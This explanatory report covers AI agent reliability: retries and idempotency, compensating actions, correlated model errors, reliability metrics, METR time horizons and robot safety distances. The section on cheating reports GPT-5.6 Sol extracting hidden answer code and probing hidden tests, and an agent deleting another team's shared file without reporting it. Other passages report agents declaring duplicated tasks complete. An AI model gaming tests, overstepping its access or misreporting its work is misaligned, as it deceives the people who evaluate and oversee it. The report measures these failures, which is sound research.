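A request's idempotency key must stay the same across retries. In 432 cases where an agent resent a slow request under its original key, no action was duplicated. In two other cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action was duplicated both times. It is safer for the harness to assign one key to each intended refund. A key computed only from the customer and the amount could block a legitimate second refund, such as when someone returns two identical $80 coats.

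Keys also work only if the receiving service honours them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on twelve business tasks, each run with and without a fault. When the reply was lost, automatic retries duplicated actions in 53% of trials with two small open models. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services used them. In a second test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the agents recovered in 33% of the trials they could complete without a fault, and in 97% when every service honoured the keys.

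Automatic retries are common. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plug-in for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times. In Li's experiment, the share of faulty runs in which the request was executed exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the harness retried without telling the model, because the harness resent requests before the model could check them. A shop should switch off such retries for payments that have no idempotency key.

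An agent can avoid issuing a refund twice and still not know whether it was issued at all. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) compared several designs by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments. The full design kept a durable record of each action, used keys, and queried the target system after a crash to find out what had happened. It repeated no action in 200 trials, while the simpler designs each repeated 117. Without the query, the design still produced no duplicates, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action.

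The full design handled actions at about one seventh the rate of the simplest one. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the measurement leaves out the time a model takes to answer, and a working agent would probably slow down much less.

Agents rarely notice when they have done something twice. Li found that in 90% of the runs where this happened, the agent reported the task as completed. The shop should compare payments with orders itself, since the agent's report will not show the second $80 payment.

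### Undoing what the agent has done

An action that makes several changes can fail after making only some of them. The refund agent might mark an order as refunded and crash before it sends the money. Sah and colleagues tested this kind of failure on four multi-part tasks, such as changing a database's structure. The figures show how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered, counting only trials that they could complete without a fault.

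| Method | Fault before any change | Fault halfway through | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where the service uses them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first rescued only one of the four tasks from a half-finished state. That task was a cloud deployment whose progress was publicly visible. In another task, the failed attempt left a lock file that blocked every retry. The agent needs both a way to see a half-finished change and a permitted way to repair it.

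One such repair is a compensating transaction, an action that offsets an earlier one. If the refund agent has paid $80 by mistake, it can charge the customer $80. In 1987, database researchers proposed dividing a long task, which they called a saga, into steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the compensating actions for the earlier steps are run in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do something similar for language-model agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that works back through a list of the actions taken.

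Compensation rarely restores the original situation. The charge to the customer's card may be declined, and, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes, nobody can unsend an email. Someone also has to know the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for asking a language model to find it, because the model may invent a wrong one. For payments, it seems better for programmers to write the reversal in advance.

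Checkpoints work for what the harness controls, such as the agent's notes and files. To prevent the double refund after a restart, the harness needs a separate log of payments that the restore does not touch. Wang and colleagues describe ACRFence, a system that keeps such a log for irreversible actions. With this log, the restored agent would still order the refund at 2:03, but the harness would return the receipt from 2:01 without paying again. This protects only actions that someone has marked as irreversible.

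The harness can also delay outside actions. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent change local data freely within a transaction, but holds messages, payments and other outside effects until it has validated them. The refund agent could hold each payment in a queue for an hour, so that a mistake found in that time could be cancelled before any money was sent. Customers would wait longer for their refunds, and the agent cannot delay an action if it needs the result for its next step.

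Few studies have measured how well compensation and checkpoints work on ordinary business tasks. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints out of their comparison because an agent cannot take a snapshot of somebody else's payment system, and compensation because the services in their study had no reverse actions on record. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

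### Keeping the agent's beliefs correct

In most of the Villanova runs, the trouble began with a false belief or a bad plan, and none of these methods corrects either one. Wang and colleagues recommend writing a task contract before work starts. It states the goal, the limits, the agent's authority and what counts as evidence of success, and it stays fixed when the plan changes. For the refund agent it might read: "Refund order 4417 once, up to $80, to the original card, after the warehouse has scanned the coat; otherwise pass the case to a clerk." The harness can check most of these terms without a language model.

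Claude judged that such a contract would have covered the fault in 67% of the runs. But a contract can itself be wrong. In 13 runs the fault arose when the task was handed over, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled description or a different task. A contract written from that description would have held the agent to the wrong goal.

Another control is to check a belief against the outside world just before acting on it. The refund agent would look up the warehouse's scan instead of relying on its own summary. Claude judged that this control would have applied to 43% of the runs. Storing each fact with its source, as in "coat returned, according to the customer", helps the harness identify which facts still need checking.

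An agent's check for errors is only as reliable as the system it consults. In tests reported by Wang and colleagues in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An out-of-date record can do more harm than no record. Li found that when frontier models had no way to look up what had happened, they usually asked a person, and they duplicated 13% of the affected actions. When they could look it up, they relied on a record that did not yet show slow requests, so they duplicated about 30%.

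Telling an agent how to recover has mixed results. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects, and injected faults such as a temporary limit on requests. If an agent tried to finish too early, it received either advice with a list of unfinished steps or a neutral reminder that it could continue. Compared with the reminder, the advice changed the success rates of three older OpenAI models by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points.

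The first of these models, GPT-4o mini, failed with advice but succeeded with the reminder in 20 runs. In all 20 failures, it met a limit that lasted one or five seconds, then reported the task as incomplete without using another tool. It may have done this because the advice told agents to report a task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice, by 7.9 points. Revised advice, with added information about what had really happened, did better than the reminder on six further tasks, with 161 correct results in 192 runs against 142. The experiment doesn't show whether the information or the new advice made the difference.

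### Asking another model

Since agents overlook evidence in their own records, a second model could review their work. Claude judged that an independent reviewer would have caught the fault in 74% of the Villanova runs, more than any other control. This figure too is an opinion based on written records, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with a reviewer in place.

A judge's average accuracy can overstate how well it catches the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the refund agent proposes a bad refund in 4% of cases, and the judge catches 90% of bad refunds in general. If it did equally well on the agent's mistakes, 0.4% of cases would end in a bad refund. But if the judge reads the same false summary as the agent and catches only half of them, 2% of cases will. The judge is more useful if it reads something the agent did not, such as the warehouse's records.

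Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for errors that two models share. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each approve 10% of bad refunds. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same bad refund 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, both models would approve 4.2% and 3.3% of bad refunds, respectively. Choosing models from different families therefore helps only a little in this example. Halving both error rates would help more, reducing the figure to 2.0% even at a correlation of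 0.36. In the tests, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families. For pairs from the same family, the figure was 9.8% or 8.4%, depending on the method used to read the models' internal activity, so mixing families had no consistent benefit.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, especially the more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with about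 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

This is bad for voting, whose benefit for the robot's sensors depended on independent failures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

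For k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. The questions were deliberately mixed in difficulty. "Right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

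Questions with a definite answer show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

How much models' errors overlap varies with the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. On 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. These studies mostly tested single answers, and many of the models were older, so the figures may not apply to current agents that issue refunds. A shop would have to measure the overlap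 on its own cases.

Voting helps with random errors. The refund agent miscounts the days in 20% of runs, and if the harness ran it three times and took the majority answer, that would fall to about 10%. But voting is unnecessary here, since one line of ordinary code can subtract the dates.

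## How is reliability measured apart from capability, and do the two rise together?

Suppose the online shop tests two refund agents on the same 100 requests and runs each request many times. Both agents decide correctly in 80% of runs. The steady agent gets the same 80 requests right every time and the other 20 wrong every time. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every request. Most benchmarks report only average success, so they would score the two agents equally.

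Two other figures tell them apart. Let p be an agent's chance of success on a task, and assume that runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

Researchers average both over the tasks in a test.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
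| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The first figure, pass@5, is useful when someone can pick out a good attempt, as when a programmer asks for five versions of a bug fix and keeps one that passes the tests. The shop can't choose among attempts, because the agent's first decision goes straight to the customer. If five customers send the same request, pass^5 is the chance that all five get the right answer.

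The last row is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University. They take the variance of success on a task, p(1 − p), divide it by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

The formula also measures agreement between runs. Two runs of the erratic agent on the same request have the same outcome 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 0.36. On this scale, an agent that succeeds in half its runs of the same request scores 0, and one whose outcome never varies scores 1.

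Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds at most, and it would succeed every time on at least a third of the tasks. If GPT-5 had instead had a 50% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 97% and its pass^5 only 3%.

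### Twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the Princeton framework, which has four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
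| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | How well it holds up when users phrase a request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
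| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence ratings than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, looks up the payment and then pays. On the next run, it looks up the payment before the order. It has used the same actions equally often, so it scores 1 for its choice of actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and the sequence is three actions long, so the agent scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for their order.

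Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = success with the disturbance / success without it,

with a maximum of 1. If rephrasing the requests lowers the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, it scores 0.75. So does an agent that falls from 20% to 15%, because the ratio removes the difference in capability.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence c between 0 and 1 after each task. With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the Brier score in this framework is

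1 − average of (c − y)².

The steady agent could in principle learn which requests it gets wrong, give those a confidence of 0 and the others 1, and score 1. The erratic agent's failures are random, so unless it can detect a mistake afterwards, the best it can do is report 80% confidence every time. That is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but the shop can't use it to choose which decisions to pass to a clerk.

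The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Consistency is itself an average of three parts (outcome, actions and resources), so outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the total. Predictability is the Brier score alone, so a third of the total depends on the agent's ratings of its own work. A refund agent that made every decision correctly would still lose points if its actions and resource use varied between runs. Rabanser and colleagues call these weighting choices subjective.

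The overall score excludes safety, but the safety score can itself hide rare disasters. It weights each violation by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so an agent that does the worst kind of harm on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks. A shop would need to see separately how often violations happen and how bad they are.

### What the Princeton tests found

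The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customers who want refunds, changed bookings or cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

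Each model attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models do not let users choose a temperature, so they ran with default settings.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. The team also changed names and formats in the tools and injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

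Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate dimensions moved very differently:

- Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order, and their use of computing resources fluctuated widely, especially on GAIA.
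- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, close to the top of the scale. They differed much more in how they coped with rephrased instructions, although the latest models generally did a little better.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Recent models broke fewer rules, and each company's most capable models complied best. The commonest violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

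The result on wording is the most awkward for the shop, because its programmers can keep the tools stable but can't control whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more. The metric may also favor smaller models because it gives a perfect score for consistent failure. A small model that never solves the hard tasks scores 1 on all of them, while a larger one that solves them half the time scores 0.

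The same property complicates the main finding. Suppose an agent improves from a 20% chance of success on every task to 80%. Its outcome consistency stays at 0.36, because (2p − 1)² has the same value at both points. If it always states its true chance of success, its Brier score also stays at 0.84. But its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continued *correct* service, and by that definition the agent has become far more reliable. The Princeton score measures only steadiness, whatever the level of success, so a small gain in it can accompany a large gain in dependable service. Reading pass^k alongside it helps in assessing reliability in the older sense.

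Using only five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent's true consistency is 0.36, but by chance it will succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks, and its measured score will average 0.49. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2. The bias affects every model, raises the scores of less consistent ones most, and shrinks with more runs.

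Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used two benchmarks with a single harness for each, and a language model judged safety. Running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at a temperature chosen for the best accuracy. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

Errors in a benchmark can distort the metrics too. Predictability and safety were better on the 26 checked tasks than on the full τ-bench for almost every agent. Wrong answer keys explain much of the difference in predictability, since an agent that is rightly confident in its solution looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the checked tasks, so bad answer keys are unlikely to explain low consistency.

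The newest models in the study were from the same generation as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. A test of current models by the research group Epoch AI suggests something similar, though it did not use these metrics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

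### Would enough capability settle the matter?

For outcomes, arithmetic supports the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be dependable anyway. If an agent's average success is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² and its pass^5 is at least a^5. Both are lowest for the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on every task.

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
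|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99.5% |

Agents that average 80% success can differ widely in consistency, but agents that average 99% can differ very little, so it becomes hard to tell a steady agent from an erratic one.

The other dimensions have no such limit. A refund agent might succeed on 99% of requests in the test's wording and on 80% in customers' own words, for a robustness score of 0.81. If it also stated 99% confidence every time, it would have a Brier score of 0.99, but its stated confidence would not help the shop find the one bad decision in a hundred. An agent can also complete its task unsafely, like the coding agent that deleted the only copy of somebody's experiment before solving its task.

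The table also depends on an average over a fixed set of tasks, but people give more capable agents harder work, where average success is lower again. METR's data can help answer the more useful question of how fast an agent's reliability improves on work of a given length.

### Task horizons at 50% and 80%

METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not the agent's working time. Agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

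Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six models, from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column divides the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
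| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The choice of success rate can change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a shorter 80% horizon. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the two models' intervals overlap at both success rates.

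Ord's original model, in which the failure rate, or hazard, is constant, predicts what these ratios should be. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

so the horizon at any other success rate s is a fixed fraction of T:

t/T = ln(s) / ln(0.5).

Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon should then succeed on 80% of tasks that take 3.2 hours. But all six measured ratios for the 80% horizon are lower than 0.32, and would put this agent's 80% horizon between one hour and 2.3 hours. The model therefore overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3.

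Ord replaced the original model with a version in which the failure rate declines, and this version does better. With its parameter k at 0.6, the fraction becomes 0.32^(1/0.6), or 0.15, well inside the measured range. This is not a clean test of either model, because METR reads both horizons off a fitted curve that differs from both models, and the fraction partly reflects that curve's shape.

### How fast failures become rarer

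METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Ord notes a matching pattern in the failure-rate analysis, where k stayed near 0.6 as models improved, while the failure rate fell by the same proportion at every point in a task. Capability and reliability therefore rise together in the sense that when the 50% horizon doubles, the 80% horizon roughly doubles too.

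For a task of fixed length, this means failures become rarer, but slowly. Suppose the shop has a one-hour job for a software agent, and k = 0.6.

| 50% horizon | Failures on a one-hour task |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 12% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

Once failures are fairly rare, each doubling of the horizon removes about a third of them, whereas under a constant hazard it would remove half. METR currently estimates that the horizon doubles every 129 days. If that trend continued, cutting failures from 5% to 1% would take about 17 months, compared with ten months under a constant hazard. A business that needs a failure rate of one in a thousand would have to wait much longer or find another way to catch errors.

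Such projections become less trustworthy as the required success rate rises. METR doesn't publish a figure for a 99% success rate. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

A 99% horizon may not even exist. Hamilton (2026), whose analysis changed Ord's mind, objects that the type of curve METR uses forces the error rate towards zero as tasks get easier, whereas even the best systems keep some baseline of random error. If an agent fails 2% of the time on the simplest task, no task is short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time.

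Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. High-reliability horizons often fall in that range, so a tiny improvement in an agent, or a tiny error in the estimate, could change them greatly.

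The level of the horizons is less certain than their growth rate. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affected all tasks equally, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons would not change. Choices in the analysis matter more as agents solve more of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

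Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements beyond that length unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and software can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from different definitions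 of a task or of success. Still, an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's tasks does not imply an 80% chance of success on three hours of a company's own work.

### When agents cheat

A success rate is also valid only if the agent actually did the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same harness. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

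| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The problem affects more than one model. According to Metavert's account of a May 2026 report, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Cheating therefore inflates success rates for long tasks on the curves METR uses to estimate both horizons.

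In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

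| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Anthropic's models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

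GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are all among the strongest models available, yet Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. A shop therefore can't predict how often a model will cheat just from knowing that it is highly capable. The developer also seems to matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

The smaller differences call for some caution, because one scenario in which an agent cheats every time adds four percentage points to its average. A single scenario could account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable, and two could account for the gap between Astra and Neon. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%, so one or two scenarios can't explain its result.

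OpenAI's low cheating rates come only months after METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company may have trained its newer models to cheat less, but the two tests used different tasks. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats, so a shop that changes its agent's instructions should measure the cheating rate again.

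## Where do these properties conflict with capability and with each other?

A hospital that lowers its robot's speed limit gets fewer deliveries, and a shop whose refund agent passes doubtful requests to a clerk gets fewer finished refunds. Some of these losses are unavoidable, but others arise because the designers have not yet made the best use of the sensors, the settings or the agent's estimate of its own accuracy. In those cases, a better design can improve one property without lowering the other.

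### Speed near people

Industrial safety standards specify how far a moving robot must stay from people. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops if it falls below a required minimum. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a formula for the minimum in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has absorbed the specification and made the formula binding. Part 1 of that standard excludes healthcare robots and service robots that deal with the public, so the hospital would be using the formula voluntarily.

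The required distance covers everything that the person and the robot could travel before the robot stands still. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write it in a form equivalent to

S = w(r + v/a) + vr + v²/(2a) + C.

Here v is the robot's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, and r is the reaction time of its sensors, controller and brakes. The person's walking speed, w, is assumed to be 1.6 metres per second unless measured. C is a margin for measurement errors and for an arm or leg that reaches in before the sensor detects it.

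Suppose the hospital robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. Each round includes 600 metres of driving and ten minutes for lifts and drawers.

| | At 1.2 m/s | At 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk before the robot stops | 2.24 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.24 m | 0.12 m |
| Braking distance | 0.72 m | 0.18 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
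| Required distance | 3.40 m | 1.78 m |
| Time for a round | 18.3 min | 26.7 min |
| Full rounds in ten hours | 32 | 22 |

Halving the speed nearly halves the required distance but reduces the hospital's rounds from 32 to 22. Most of the distance comes from the assumption that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it stops.

People will enter the 3.40-metre zone of the faster setting more often than the 1.78-metre zone of the slower one. If each entry makes the robot stop and lose 20 seconds, 25 extra stops per round would cancel the 500 seconds saved by driving faster. In a busy corridor, the slower robot may therefore deliver more. Braking harder would help at either speed, but it could spill the medicines.

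Bajrami and colleagues used this effect to increase output in two factory cells without breaking the distance rule. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. A program then replayed their paths against each permitted zone, counted the stops each zone would have caused, and recommended the one that lost the least time. In one cell the required distance shrank from 1.74 to 1.44 metres, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The camera data only informed the safety engineer's choice of zone, so errors in it could waste time but not weaken the protection.

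The study covered only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private. The researchers could not recruit more companies because firms were reluctant to change a safety set-up that had already passed acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The method may therefore be most useful before a robot enters service.

Better sensing can let a robot work faster, but it may make the robot less safe if it fails to detect people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, used neural networks to locate a worker's body in camera images while a robot arm tightened screws on an engine block. When the worker came close, the arm slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the permitted force and pressure. The arm finished up to 35% sooner than when it always moved at that slow speed, and over 15% sooner than with a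 laser scanner. However, one of the networks failed to detect people at all in certain poses. The test involved one person and one task, and the system has no safety certification.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method with a similar risk. The robot would use a thermal camera to tell people from vehicles, and leave the walking distance out of the formula when a vehicle approaches. For the hospital robot at 1.2 metres per second, that would cut the required distance to a cart from 3.40 to 1.16 metres. If the robot mistakes a warm cart for a person, it only loses time. But the wider-angled of the two cameras tested could not tell a person from an empty room beyond about two metres, so a robot that relied on it would treat a nurse three metres away as a cart.

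### Answering and declining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting its doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". It argues that developers who optimise models for such scores teach them to guess.

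Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and tell the model so in the question. If the model is right with probability p, answering gains on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains 0.5 points on average by answering, one that is 90% sure gains nothing, and one that is 80% sure loses a point. The penalty can reflect the stakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets it at 4 for assistants that answer from a company's documents, so answering gains points on average only above 80% confidence.

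Suppose the refund agent has 100 requests. It estimates a 98% chance that its decision is correct for each of 80 requests and a 60% chance for each of the other 20, and these estimates are accurate.

| | Right | Wrong | Sent to a clerk | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides all 100 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 0 | 90.4 | 4.0 |
| Decides only the 80 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 20 | 78.4 | 64.0 |

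By declining the 20 doubtful requests, the agent avoids eight wrong decisions and gives up twelve right ones. It scores higher on accuracy if it decides every request, but much better by declining once the penalty is counted. It loses the twelve right decisions because it cannot tell which requests it would get wrong. If it could, it would be able to decline only those eight and keep the other twelve. The conflict therefore shrinks as an agent's confidence better separates its successes from its failures.

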